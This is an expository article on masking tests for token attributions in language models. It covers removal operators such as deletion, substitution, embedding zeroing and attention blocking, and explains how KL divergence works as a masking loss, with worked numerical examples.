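# Masking tests for input attributions: measuring what a language model loses when tokens are removed

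## What a masking test asks of an attribution

An input attribution scores each token in a language model's input by how much it contributed to a given output. A masking test checks these scores by removing some of the tokens, running the model again and measuring how much the output changes. If the scores are right, removing high-scoring tokens should change the output a lot, and removing low-scoring ones should hardly change it. Researchers use these tests mainly to choose between attribution methods, which often give different scores for the same sentence.

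### Tokens and output distributions

The model reads its input as tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list called the model's vocabulary. A stock example in the field is the prompt "The capital of France is", which appears in Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution from an interpretability group at Northeastern University. In most vocabularies, each word of this prompt is a single token. Given the prompt, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. These probabilities add up to one and form the output distribution. A capable model gives "Paris" a high probability and spreads the rest over continuations such as "a" or "located".

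The model writes a longer answer by picking a token from the distribution, appending it to the text and computing a new distribution. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) deliberately treats a language model only as a source of these conditional probabilities. A masking test likewise needs only the model's inputs and output probabilities. Shilpika and colleagues note that the probabilities are easy to get when the model runs on one's own machine rather than behind a chatbot or a vendor's interface.

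Decoder-only models, of which the GPT series is the best-known family, predict each token only from the tokens before it. BERT, which Google researchers published in 2018, was trained to fill gaps in a sentence. A special mask token replaced some of the words, and BERT had to predict them from the words on both sides. Researchers then usually adapt such a model to classification, so that its output distribution covers a few labels, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review, instead of a whole vocabulary.

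The difference matters because much of the published evidence on masking tests comes from BERT classifiers, while much current interest is in decoder-only models. BERT is pretrained on inputs with masked tokens and decoder-only models ordinarily are not, so a finding about one kind may not apply to the other.

### Where the scores come from

For the prompt "The capital of France is", an attribution for the output "Paris" would give each word a score. Most people would expect "France" to score highest. Bau Lab suggests that "capital" may also score high, since it determines what kind of answer is needed.

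Gradient methods compute how much the output would change if a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model, changed slightly. Attention methods start from the attention weights, which control how much information the model passes from one token position to another. Perturbation methods change or remove tokens and score each one by how the output changes. LIME and SHAP, two of the most popular attribution methods, are perturbation methods. LIME fits a simple linear model to the results of many random removals, and SHAP averages a token's effect over all the combinations of other tokens that might be present.

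A reader usually sees the result as a heat map of the text, with stronger colours on the tokens that have higher scores. People are quick to judge a heat map by whether it makes sense to them. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) recounts a typical case, in which three methods produced heat maps for the phrase "used to be my favorite" from a Yelp review. The inventors of one method argued that theirs was better because only their map marked "favorite" as positive and "used to be" as negative. That matches how a person reads the phrase, but it doesn't show that the network processed it that way.

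### Why a convincing heat map can be wrong

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the field its standard terms for judging explanations. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either without the other, and they argue that high plausibility with low faithfulness may be the most dangerous combination. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's real reasons.

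They also use an invented system to show that an attribution can be useful without being faithful. The system displays a heat map with every answer, highlighting random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better at their task because the nicer-looking maps accompany the correct answers, even though the highlighted tokens have nothing to do with how the model works.

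Real methods have failed in less contrived ways. In 2018 experiments summarised by Bau Lab, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps for a trained network with those for a network with random weights. Guided backpropagation, a popular technique, produced similar-looking maps for both, so its maps could hardly have reflected what the trained network had learned.

Another reason to distrust a sensible-looking map is that the model may not have sensible grounds for its answer. Ju and colleagues trained a BERT model on RACE, a set of reading-comprehension problems that each have a passage, a question and several candidate answers. The model chose the right answer 65.7% of the time. When they replaced every question with an empty string, it kept its original choice in 64.0% of cases, and in most of those its confidence fell by less than 0.1. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, since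 a typical problem has only four candidates, but chance alone would not come near 64%. For many of these problems, then, a heat map that highlighted the key words of the question would look right to a reader but would describe the model less accurately than an absurd-looking map that ignored the question.

Asking people to rate heat maps therefore can't establish whether an attribution is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge an explanation's faithfulness, they wouldn't need the explanation. They also rule out using human-provided correct answers, because an attribution has to account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes. If a model completes the prompt with "Lyon", the attribution should identify the tokens that produced "Lyon", whether or not that answer is correct.

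Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, ran eight attribution methods on models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The methods that agreed best with human highlights differed from those that did best on faithfulness.

### The test, step by step

Jacovi and Goldberg suggest treating a heat map as a claim about which parts of the input matter more than others. A claim of that sort has consequences that one can check without asking anybody's opinion. The check runs as follows:

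1. Run the model on the full prompt and record its output distribution, P.
2. Remove one or more tokens, choosing them by their attribution scores. The rule for taking a token's information away is the removal operator; deletion is the simplest.
3. Run the model on what remains and record the new distribution, Q.
4. Reduce the difference between P and Q to one number, the masking loss. A common choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another.
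5. Compare the masking loss with what the scores led one to expect.

Without "France", the prompt doesn't specify which country's capital is meant, so the probability of "Paris" should fall and the probabilities of other continuations should rise. Removing the opening "The" should leave "Paris" with most of its probability. If the model behaves this way, an attribution that ranks "The" above "France" will do badly on this prompt. But if "Paris" stays probable without "France", the test will count against an attribution that ranks "France" above "The", even though that ranking looked right.

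Step 5 can take several forms. The tester may remove tokens one at a time and correlate the scores with the losses, or may remove all the top-scored tokens together and look for a large change, then remove the bottom-scored ones and look for a small change. Each form compares the model's output on the masked prompt with its output on the full prompt, so none needs human labels.

The procedure also rests on assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that heat maps and erasure tests both presuppose that different parts of the input contribute independently, an assumption they decline to endorse. In the example, "capital" and "France" clearly work as a pair. A prompt with tokens removed may also be unlike anything in the training data, in which case part of the change in output is a reaction to the unfamiliar input.

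### Masking as a method and masking as a test

Researchers removed inputs to produce explanations before they used removal to judge explanations. *Explaining Classifications For Individual Instances* (Robnik-Sikonja and Kononenko, 2008) explains a classifier's individual predictions by giving each feature value a contribution, which is found by comparing the model's predictions with and without knowledge of that value.

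Zeiler and Fergus (2013) applied the idea to images in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. To test whether a classifier was locating the object or relying on its surroundings, they slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at each position. In a picture of a pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top label changed to "tennis ball". In another picture, with several objects in it, the strongest feature in one of the network's upper layers responded to people's faces, but the classifier's output was sensitive to the dog. A network's answer can therefore depend on something other than what is most active inside it, and removal measures that dependence. When the loss from covering something is itself the score, the method is called occlusion.

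Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied it to words. They erased one word at a time from sentences in film reviews and scored the word by the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct sentiment label. Words such as "masterpiece" and "dreadful" scored near the top. Some scores were negative, meaning the model did better without the word. In "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", for example, "bonehead" made the model less confident in the correct label, strongly positive. Li and colleagues also searched for the smallest set of words whose removal would change the model's decision, which can catch combinations that single erasures miss. Because they measured against the correct label, their scores show which words help the model to be right, whereas faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense requires measuring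 against the output the model actually gave.

In 2020, *Explaining by Removing*, by Covert, Lundberg and Lee, described 26 existing explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, as variations on removal. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which aspect of the model's behaviour they measure, and how they turn the results into scores. Covert and colleagues trace this approach to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two situations that are alike except in one circumstance and attributes the difference in outcome to that circumstance. Removal can show that a feature affects the model's output, but not whether the feature matters in the world outside the model.

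For a prompt of n tokens, the simplest form of occlusion runs the model once on the full text and n more times, each with a different token removed. A token's score is how much the probability of the chosen output falls when that token is removed. In evaluation, the scores come from another method, such as a gradient method, and masking provides the standard for judging them.

Removing tokens to test an attribution is nearly the same procedure as removing them to compute one, and Ju and colleagues think this is a serious flaw. A common test removes the top few per cent of tokens and averages the fall in the probability of the predicted label. If the test deletes just one token, it becomes occlusion (the version known as leave-one-out). They argue that the tester is then measuring how closely one attribution method resembles another and calling the resemblance faithfulness. To support this,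 they compared three methods on a BERT sentiment classifier and found that they could make any of them come out best by changing how the test removed words. Leave-one-out, which deletes words, came out best when the test did the same, while a method that averages over plausible substitutes came out best when the test replaced words with BERT's guesses.

Bau Lab, by contrast, calls ablation "ground truth", though it warns on the same page that ablation produces unnatural inputs. The label is too generous, but the test still has some value. If removing "France" leaves the probability of "Paris" unchanged, that is a fact about the model, and a gradient score that ranks "France" highest needs an explanation. The circularity is worst when the attribution being tested also came from occlusion, with the same removal operator and the same measure of change. Testing one token at a time would then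 compare each score with itself. Removing several tokens together is more informative, because single-token scores do not determine the effect of a joint removal.

One way to avoid this circularity is to judge occlusion by something other than masking. Zaman and Belinkov computed attributions for an English sentence and its translations, matched up the words, and correlated the scores. Occlusion had an average correlation of 0.148. A method that multiplies each embedding by its gradient reached 0.720, but only when they combined the embedding's dimensions by one formula; with a plain average, it fell to 0.059. The ranking therefore depends a good deal on how the dimensions are combined. Ju and colleagues also object to consistency tests, because a network may process two similar inputs in different ways, in which case faithful scores should differ.

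## Ways of removing a token

A tester can remove "France" from the prompt "The capital of France is" by deleting it, by replacing it with a filler token, or by leaving the text unchanged and preventing the model from using it. Each removal operator gives its own distribution Q, and so its own masking loss for the same token.

### Removal as one of three choices

Covert and colleagues sort explanation methods by three independent choices: the removal operator, the output behaviour and the summary. Two methods can therefore differ in only one of them. Occlusion sets one feature at a time to zero and measures the model's prediction. CXPlain does the same but measures the prediction's error. RISE removes random groups of features and scores each feature by the average prediction over the runs that kept it. PredDiff differs from occlusion only in the removal operator, because it averages the prediction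 over values that the feature could plausibly have had. A masking test involves the same three choices, and a tester who changes several at once can't tell which one changed the result.

Covert and colleagues also define what removal should achieve. Let f be the model, x the full input and S the set of features to keep. The operator turns f into a function F(x, S) that must ignore everything outside S, so if two inputs x and x′ agree on S, then F(x, S) = F(x′, S). In most methods, F also has to match f when S contains every feature. For the example prompt, the first condition means that Q should be the same whether the removed word was "France" or "Peru". Some operators for text fail this condition, as does blurring part of a photograph, which leaves large shapes such as mountains visible.

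### Deleting the token

A language model accepts prompts of different lengths, so the tester can delete "France" from "The capital of France is", leaving "The capital of is". Deletion meets the condition because nothing in the new prompt depends on which country the original named. It is usually not an option for a model that predicts from a table, because such a model usually needs a value in every column.

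Deleting a token also shortens the prompt and shifts every later token one place earlier, so "is" moves from fifth place to fourth. BERT and GPT-2 add a learned vector for each position, so every token after the gap gets a different position vector. Llama and many other recent models encode the distances between tokens instead, so only the distances between tokens on opposite sides of the gap shrink.

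The new prompt is also ungrammatical, and part of the masking loss may come from the odd sequence "of is". Other deletions leave a grammatical sentence with a different meaning, as when "not" is removed from "not worth seeing".

Editing the text and tokenizing it again can also change several tokens at once, because the tokenizer may split or merge the neighbouring characters differently. Deleting the token from the token list avoids this, but it can produce a sequence that the tokenizer would never make from any text.

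Deletion measures how the model responds to the shorter prompt, which is useful if users might leave the word out. It measures how much the model relied on the word's content less directly, because the loss also includes the effects of shifted token positions and broken grammar.

### Putting another token in its place

Substituting a single token for the removed one preserves the prompt's length and the position of every other token. But the replacement is also input, and the model may have learned a meaning for it in training.

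The mask token is the most natural choice for BERT, which was trained to predict masked tokens. Masking "France" therefore measures what the model loses when the input shows that a word is there but not which one. However, fine-tuning BERT as a classifier usually involves no masks and may weaken what it learned about them. Masks also leak a little information, since a rare name that the tokenizer splits into three tokens becomes three masks, which reveal its length in tokens.

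Decoder-only models ordinarily have no mask token, so testers use other tokens instead. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, use the end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of a document or an answer. Their test replaces the sentences of a prompt with end-of-sequence tokens one after another, starting with the highest-scored sentence, and records the probability of the model's original output at each step. This token is a doubtful substitute for missing text because developers often train models on unrelated documents separated by such a token, and a model may learn from this that text before the token has little bearing on what follows. Replacing a sentence in the middle of a prompt could then also weaken the influence of all the sentences before it.

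Some of the attribution methods that Walker and Ewetz compare use the same replacement token as the test, which raises the problem of circularity again. In one of their experiments, Llama 3 8B answers multi-step reasoning questions, and a lower score means that the output's probability fell faster. Without Walker and Ewetz's own refinement, the two methods that replace sentences with end-of-sequence tokens score 0.332 and 0.341. ReAGent, which fills gaps with another model's guesses, scores 0.358. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline embedding to the real one, scores 0.474, although its baseline is also the end-of-sequence embedding. Sharing the replacement token therefore can't explain most of the differences. The three better methods all change the input and measure the effect on the output, as the test does.

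*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces tokens with padding in models that take both images and text. Padding tokens fill out short inputs so that a computer can process inputs of different lengths together. Models normally ignore the padded positions, so training gives the padding embedding little or no meaning, and a model that has to read it may react unpredictably. Yuan and colleagues put this embedding at every image position, or at every text position, and measure how far the log-probability of the model's response falls. They use these drops to rescale image scores against text scores, so the padding helps to produce the attribution.

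*DMDINTEL* (Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov, 2026) replaces the top-scored tokens with whitespace characters and reports how far a classifier's accuracy and confidence fall. Unlike padding, whitespace occurs throughout ordinary text. But many tokenizers attach the space before a word to the word itself and merge several spaces into one token, so making the replacement in the text, before tokenization, may still change the neighbouring tokens and the length of the prompt.

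### Zeroing or averaging the embedding

A tester with access to the model's internals can leave the token in place and change its embedding. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the embeddings of the top-scored tokens with zero vectors and measures the probability of the correct next token. In a second test, it zeroes the embeddings of all the other tokens instead.

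A zero vector may look like the absence of input, but the model still processes that position. When a token looks back over the text, it compares its query vector q with the key vector k of each position. The attention weight of position i is

exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d),

where d is the length of the vectors. The model then adds up the positions' value vectors, using these weights. In the first layer of a Llama-style model without bias terms, a zero embedding produces a zero query, key and value. With a zero key, the term on top of the fraction is exp(0) = 1, so the position still receives some attention and contributes nothing in return. Its own zero query gives every earlier position equal weight, so it collects an average of their values. From the second layer on, later tokens can read that average.

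Zeroing removes everything specific to "France", so it meets Covert's condition. It also keeps the prompt's length and, in Llama-style models, all the positions. In BERT and GPT-2, the tester must decide whether to zero only the word's embedding or also the position vector that the model adds to it. Either way, the test measures how the model responds when one position holds a vector that corresponds to no token.

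The tester can instead replace the token's embedding with a mean embedding, averaged over the vocabulary or a set of documents. Covert and colleagues count zeros as a special case of default values, which may also be averages. A mean embedding keeps whatever most embeddings have in common and removes only what distinguishes "France" from a typical token, but it still doesn't correspond to an actual word.

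The same operator can have very different effects depending on which tokens it is allowed to change. For short factual prompts, Jantsch and colleagues allow the test to zero any token except special ones. For film reviews, they zero only tokens in the review, because zeroing parts of the unfinished sentence just before the answer would distort the result. Their score measures how much of the correct token's probability remains. When tokens are zeroed at random, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scores 14.22 on the factual prompts and 84.44 on the reviews. The reviews are longer and more repetitive, and the instructions remain readable, so random zeroing reduces the probability much less.

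### Blocking attention and zeroing values

A tester can also leave the input unchanged and stop other tokens from attending to the removed one. Setting the attention scores for "France" to minus infinity makes its attention weights zero, and the model redistributes the attention to the remaining positions. The tester has to do this in every layer and for every later token. If only the final "is" is blocked from attending to "France", it may still get the same information from an intermediate token that attended to "France" in an earlier layer. Blocking "France" completely meets Covert's condition and keeps the other tokens in their original positions, with an unused position between "of" and "is".

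Value Zeroing, which Mohebbi and colleagues introduced in 2023, sets a token's value vector to zero within a layer but keeps the attention weights. Suppose "is" gives 40% of its attention to "France", 30% to "capital" and 30% to the other tokens. Blocking attention to "France" would raise the share for "capital" to 50% and the combined share for the other tokens to 50%. Value Zeroing leaves all the shares unchanged, but the 40% given to "France" now multiplies a zero vector and contributes nothing. The method therefore removes what a token contributes through its value but keeps its effect on the attention weights. It fails Covert's condition, because "Peru" in place of "France" might have attracted a different share of attention.

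AtMan, another method from 2023, reduces a token's attention scores without blocking attention to it completely. It measures how sensitive the output is when the model attends less to the token, so its scores are not directly comparable with losses from full removal.

These operators require control over the model's internal computation, and zeroing requires access to its embeddings. Deletion and substitution work with any interface that accepts a prompt and returns probabilities.

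### Recomputed and frozen attention

A tester who zeroes a token's embedding also has to decide how to handle attention. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, run the test with both dynamic and fixed routing. With dynamic routing, the model recomputes attention from the altered prompt. With fixed routing, it reuses the attention weights saved from the run on the full prompt.

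Suppose "capital" matters mainly because it makes "is" attend to "France". With dynamic routing, removing "capital" can redirect attention away from "France", and the masking loss includes that effect. With fixed routing, "is" attends to "France" as before, so "capital" may appear to matter little. Fixed routing measures the content that a token passes along the original routes. It breaks Covert's condition for the same reason as Value Zeroing, since the saved attention weights depend on the removed token.

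Huang and Chan describe dynamic routing as a test of which words could be useful to the model, and fixed routing as a local test within the context of the original input. Dynamic routing is closer to what would happen if someone gave the model the damaged prompt. But the model may compensate by attending to other words, or the zero vectors may disrupt its attention.

### How much the operator matters

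Ju and colleagues compared deleting words with filling the gaps, and found that the choice of operator can change which attribution method ranks first. Covert and colleagues studied the effect more systematically, but on a table of census data. Their model predicted from 12 features whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They combined six ways of removing features with five ways of summarising the effects, and compared the resulting scores for 256 people. Default values (the average or the most common value) and random values drawn evenly from each feature's range both gave very different scores from most of the other operators. Two operators that drew values from the actual data gave nearly identical scores, although only one preserved the relationships among the removed features. That agreement may not carry over to text, whose parts depend on each other much more strongly.

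Huang and Chan used language models and changed only the routing. They tested nine sets of scores, one of them random, on five datasets. Their measure is higher when removing high-scored tokens changes the output more. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with dynamic routing, their own method, Grad-ELLM, comes first with an average of 0.919. Value Zeroing comes eighth with 0.766, just below random scores. With fixed routing, Value Zeroing comes first with 0.532 and Grad-ELLM drops to seventh with 0.500.

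Most of this reversal comes from one dataset, BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about passages. The measure divides each change in output by the change from zeroing the whole input. On BoolQ with dynamic routing, removing part of the input changed Llama's output more than removing all of it, and the scores ranged from 1.557 to 2.398, far above those for the other datasets. Averaged over the other four datasets, Value Zeroing ranks first under both kinds of routing, followed by raw attention and then DeepLIFT, a gradient-based method. Grad-ELLM ranks fourth with dynamic routing and seventh with fixed routing.

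Grad-ELLM also had an advantage in the dynamic test, because Huang and Chan used scores from that test to choose how many layers it should use for each model and dataset. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, Grad-ELLM ranks first with both dynamic and fixed routing, while Saliency, which uses plain gradients, rises from last with dynamic routing to second with fixed. Routing clearly affects the rankings, but the swap at the top of the Llama rankings makes the effect look larger than it is.

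### What to remove, and how many runs it takes

Removing a single token can remove only part of a word. If a tokenizer splits "unhappy" into "un" and "happy", deleting "un" leaves an ordinary word with the opposite meaning. Many testers therefore remove whole words. Removing a whole phrase can be better still. For example, removing "of France" from the example prompt leaves "The capital is", which is still grammatical.

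Walker and Ewetz remove whole sentences, mainly to save computation. In one of their datasets, each prompt contains nine factual claims and an instruction to list some of them, so there are only about ten units to remove. A large loss shows that the removed sentence mattered, but not which words in it did.

Removing n units one at a time, as in occlusion, takes n + 1 forward passes, so a review with 400 tokens needs 401 passes, or 21 if the tester divides it into 20 sentences. In a decoder-only model, removing a token doesn't affect the computation for the tokens before it, so the tester can save those results and recompute only what follows.

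Yuan and colleagues use the largest units of all. They treat the image and the text as two units and run the model with both, with either one alone and with neither. If D(I), D(T) and D(I,T) are the falls in log-probability after removing the image, the text and both, they credit the image with

½[D(I) + D(I,T) − D(T)].

This is the average of the effect of removing the image when the text is present and the effect when the text has already been removed. Computing it takes four runs. The same approach for n units takes 2ⁿ runs, which is 32 for the five words of the example prompt and more than a million for a 20-word prompt.

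Huang and Chan report that, on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Value Zeroing takes 45.20 seconds per review, compared with 0.32 seconds for Grad-ELLM, which doesn't remove tokens one by one. Jantsch and colleagues designed their method to avoid the same extra computation, and it needs one forward and one backward pass regardless of prompt length.

Testing an attribution requires extra runs of the model. Huang and Chan's ordinary deletion test removes 5% of the tokens at each step, so it needs 20 masked runs for a prompt of any length. Their main test masks tokens at random, at 19 levels of removal with 15 samples each, so it needs 285 masked runs per input for each attribution method and each of the two measures they report.

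Longer answers take more work to score. Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes*, the documentation for a widely used attribution library, describes two ways of scoring an answer after removing part of the prompt. By default, the software goes through the answer token by token, as in actual generation. For a 100-token prompt and a 25-token answer, removing one prompt token at a time takes 2,525 steps, although reusing saved results reduces the computation for most of them. The alternative processes the prompt and the whole answer in one pass, which reduces the count to 101. This faster option may give slightly different output values, according to the documentation.

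## What the KL divergence measures when a token is masked

The KL loss reduces the difference between P, the output distribution on the full prompt, and Q, the distribution on the masked prompt, to one number:

D(P‖Q) = Σᵥ P(v) log(P(v)/Q(v)).

The sum runs over every possible output v. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. The loss is zero if P and Q are identical and positive otherwise.

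Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, used this measure to find which dimensions of a model's internal representations affect its behaviour. They set one dimension at a time to zero and averaged the KL divergence over 10,000 predictions. They preferred it to accuracy and to perplexity (a standard score for how well a model predicts a text) because they wanted to know how much the predictions changed rather than whether the model got worse at a task, and the same reasoning applies to attributions.

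Here are some invented probabilities for "The capital of France is", with every output except "Paris" and "Lyon" grouped as "other":

| Prompt | Paris | Lyon | other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "France" masked | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| "The" masked | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Masking "France" gives a KL loss of

0.90 log(0.90/0.10) + 0.05 log(0.05/0.05) + 0.05 log(0.05/0.85) = 1.98 + 0 − 0.14 = 1.84 nats.

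Masking "The" gives 0.0202 − 0.0091 − 0.0091, or about 0.002 nats.

Grouping outputs can lower the KL loss but never raise it, because it ignores shifts in probability within the group. If a vendor's interface returns probabilities for only a few tokens, and they are the same tokens for both prompts, the tester can group all the rest and get a lower bound on the true loss.

### An average of log-probability drops

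The term log(P(v)/Q(v)) is how much the log-probability of output v falls when the token is masked. For one chosen output, this is the target drop. The KL loss is the average of these drops over all outputs, weighted by the probabilities the model gave them on the full prompt. When "France" is masked, the drop is 2.20 for "Paris", zero for "Lyon" and −2.83 for "other", which became more probable. The KL loss is therefore 1.84.

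If the model is almost certain of the target, the KL loss and the target drop are usually close, because the target has nearly all the weight in the KL sum. When the model is less certain, they can differ greatly. Suppose P gives the target "Paris" 0.5, "Lyon" 0.4 and "other" 0.1, and masking a token swaps the probabilities of "Lyon" and "other". "Paris" keeps its probability, so the target drop is zero, but the KL loss is 0.416 nats.

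Whether this token matters depends on what the attribution is meant to explain. If the attribution explains the probability of "Paris", a score of zero is correct, and a test based on the KL loss would wrongly count it as a mistake. If the attribution explains the whole prediction, the token should get a substantial score, and the target drop misses the token's effect.

The KL loss is also never negative, so it doesn't show whether a token raised or lowered the probability of a particular output. Suppose "Paris" starts at 0.5 and all other outputs share the rest. Masking one token raises "Paris" to 0.7, and masking another lowers it to 0.3. With the other outputs grouped together, both losses are 0.087 nats, although the first token had been lowering the probability of "Paris" and the second had been raising it. The target drops have different signs, at −0.34 and 0.51. Conmy and colleagues,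 in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), point out the same contrast between KL divergence and the logit difference, which is the gap between the model's raw scores for a correct and an incorrect output. A change in that gap can be positive or negative.

Some attribution methods give signed scores. *DeltaTrace* (2026), for example, replaces part of the prompt with end-of-sequence tokens, measures the change in the response's log-probability score, and divides that change among the replaced tokens. The contributions add up to the whole change, and some can be negative. To compare such scores with KL losses, a tester would have to discard the signs, and so could not detect a score with the right size but the wrong sign.

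Some evidence suggests that looking at the whole distribution finds important tokens that a target drop misses. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, train models on maths problems and give more credit to the tokens of a solution that affect its final answer. They find these tokens by replacing each one with a padding token and computing the KL loss on the answer. To check the scores, they took 500 solutions, swapped individual tokens for the model's second choice, let the model finish and recorded whether the final answer changed between right and wrong.

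Two versions of the KL loss recovered more of the pivotal tokens than the drop in the answer's average log-likelihood did. The better version also led to slightly more accurate models after training, with 92.0% against 91.0% on one set of maths problems and 78.4% against 77.3% on another. Li, Kang and colleagues suggest that this is because a single likelihood doesn't reflect changes elsewhere in the distribution. That is plausible, but the gaps in accuracy are small, and the way each score treats the sign of the change may also contribute. Their likelihood score puts a token at the bottom of the ranking if masking it makes the answer more probable, while the KL loss ranks the token by the size of the change.

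Heimersheim and Nanda take the opposite view in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to experiments that copy internal activations from one run of a model into another. They recommend KL divergence for comparing the full output, but when measures give conflicting results, they trust the difference in logits or log-probabilities most. Their experiments usually concern a specific task with a known right and wrong answer, so a signed measure of performance on that task suits them.

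### Which distribution comes first

The KL divergence depends on the order of P and Q. For "France", D(P‖Q) is 1.84 nats and D(Q‖P) is 2.19 nats. D(Q‖P) is larger because it weights each output by its probability after masking, which is 0.85 for "other".

The forward KL divergence, D(P‖Q), is large when masking makes improbable an output that had high probability on the full prompt. The reverse, D(Q‖P), is large when masking gives high probability to an output that was improbable before. If masking raises the probability of a stray output from 0.001 to 0.1 and shrinks all the others in proportion, the forward divergence is 0.100 nats and the reverse is 0.367. An attribution is supposed to explain the model's output on the full prompt, which is a good reason to use the forward divergence, since it takes its weights from that prompt's probabilities.

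The forward KL divergence is infinite if any output has a positive probability under P and zero probability under Q. *Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds* (2023) excludes this case in its definition of the divergence. In theory, a language model's output layer never produces an exact zero, but software may round a tiny probability down to zero, or the tester may use a distribution that keeps only the most likely tokens. Using log-probabilities over the full vocabulary throughout the calculation avoids both problems.

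### Small changes, rare outputs and temperature

For small changes, the KL loss grows roughly with the square of the change in the probabilities. When "The" is masked, the log-probability of "Paris" falls by 0.022, but rises in the log-probabilities of the other two outputs almost cancel this fall in the average. Masking "France" causes about 98 times the target drop that masking "The" does, but about 920 times the KL loss. Both measures give the same ranking, but the correlation between attribution scores and losses could differ considerably depending on which measure is used.

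*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) gradually replaced GPT-2's internal activations with other activations and found that the KL divergence stayed nearly flat before rising sharply. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change, which also helps to explain this curve. A similar step appeared even when the changes were linear and made just before the output layer, where there is hardly any network left to produce a threshold. A flat stretch in a plot of KL losses is therefore poor evidence that the model ignores small changes.

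A large loss may also come from an output that was never the most probable. Suppose that masking a token lowers the probability of "Lyon" from 0.05 to one in a million and that "Paris" gains the difference, rising to about 0.95. The KL loss is 0.49 nats, more than a quarter of the loss for "France", although the model now gives its original answer a higher probability. Each very rare output has less influence because its weight is so small. An output with a probability of 0.0001 adds only about 0.0014 nats even if it becomes a million times less probable.

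Losses also depend on the temperature, which divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. Values above 1 flatten the distribution and values below 1 sharpen it. If "other" counts as a single output, masking "France" gives a loss of 0.57 nats at a temperature of 2, 1.84 at the usual setting of 1, and 4.25 at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, all the probability collects on one token, and the loss approaches zero if masking doesn't change that token and infinity if it does. Losses are comparable only at the same temperature, and even then a model with more confident predictions tends to have larger losses.

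### What a small loss guarantees

Pinsker's inequality turns a KL loss into a limit on how far any probability can have moved. For every set of outputs S,

|P(S) − Q(S)| ≤ √(D(P‖Q)/2).

For "The", the limit is 3.2 percentage points, and the largest actual change was 2 points, for "Paris". The limit for "France" is 96 points, which is hardly informative, and above 2 nats the inequality gives no limit.

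The inequality is useful because S can be any set, including one the tester never thought to check. Li, Kang and colleagues apply it to the set of all answers an automatic checker would accept. If masking a token causes almost no KL loss, it can't have changed the chance of an acceptable answer by much, however many ways there are of writing that answer. A target drop of zero doesn't rule out a large change, as the 30-point shift between "Lyon" and "other" showed.

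A large KL divergence does not guarantee a large shift in probability. The disappearance of "Lyon" moved only five percentage points of probability but added 0.49 nats to the divergence. A tester who finds a large divergence still needs to look at which outputs changed.

### When "information loss" is literally true

Researchers often describe the KL loss as the information lost when a token is removed. Li, Kang and colleagues use the phrase, and so do Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, whose attribution scores include a KL loss. Information theory defines the information that X carries about Y as their mutual information, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y from learning X. An average KL loss equals this quantity only if the masked model makes one particular prediction.

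Hold the rest of the prompt fixed as "The capital of ___ is", and let X be the token in the gap. X might be "France", "Peru" or "Japan", and p(x) is the probability of each token given the words around it. Let Pₓ be the model's output distribution with token x in place. The average prediction is

M = Σₓ p(x)Pₓ.

M is the prediction one would make with all of the model's information except the token. If "France" is the right filler 10% of the time, and the model hardly ever predicts "Paris" for other countries, M gives "Paris" a probability of about 0.09.

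Now suppose that the tester masks the gap and gets Q, and that Q is the same whichever token was there. This is the condition that Covert and colleagues set for a removal operator. Averaged over the possible tokens, the KL loss is Σₓ p(x)D(Pₓ‖Q). To see what it contains, split the logarithm into two parts:

log(Pₓ(v)/Q(v)) = log(Pₓ(v)/M(v)) + log(M(v)/Q(v)).

Averaging the first part over outputs and tokens gives Σₓ p(x)D(Pₓ‖M), which is exactly the mutual information between the token and the output, given the rest of the prompt. In the second part, the token affects only the weights, and the weights Pₓ(v) average to M(v). The second part therefore becomes D(M‖Q), and

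average KL loss = information + D(M‖Q).

Averaging both sides over many prompts turns the first term into the conditional mutual information between the token and the output. The mismatch term, D(M‖Q), is zero if the masked model gives the average prediction and positive otherwise, so the average KL loss can overstate this information but never understate it.

This result is known as the golden formula. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) gives it as a minimum over all distributions Q. The average KL divergence is smallest when Q is the average prediction, and that smallest value is the mutual information.

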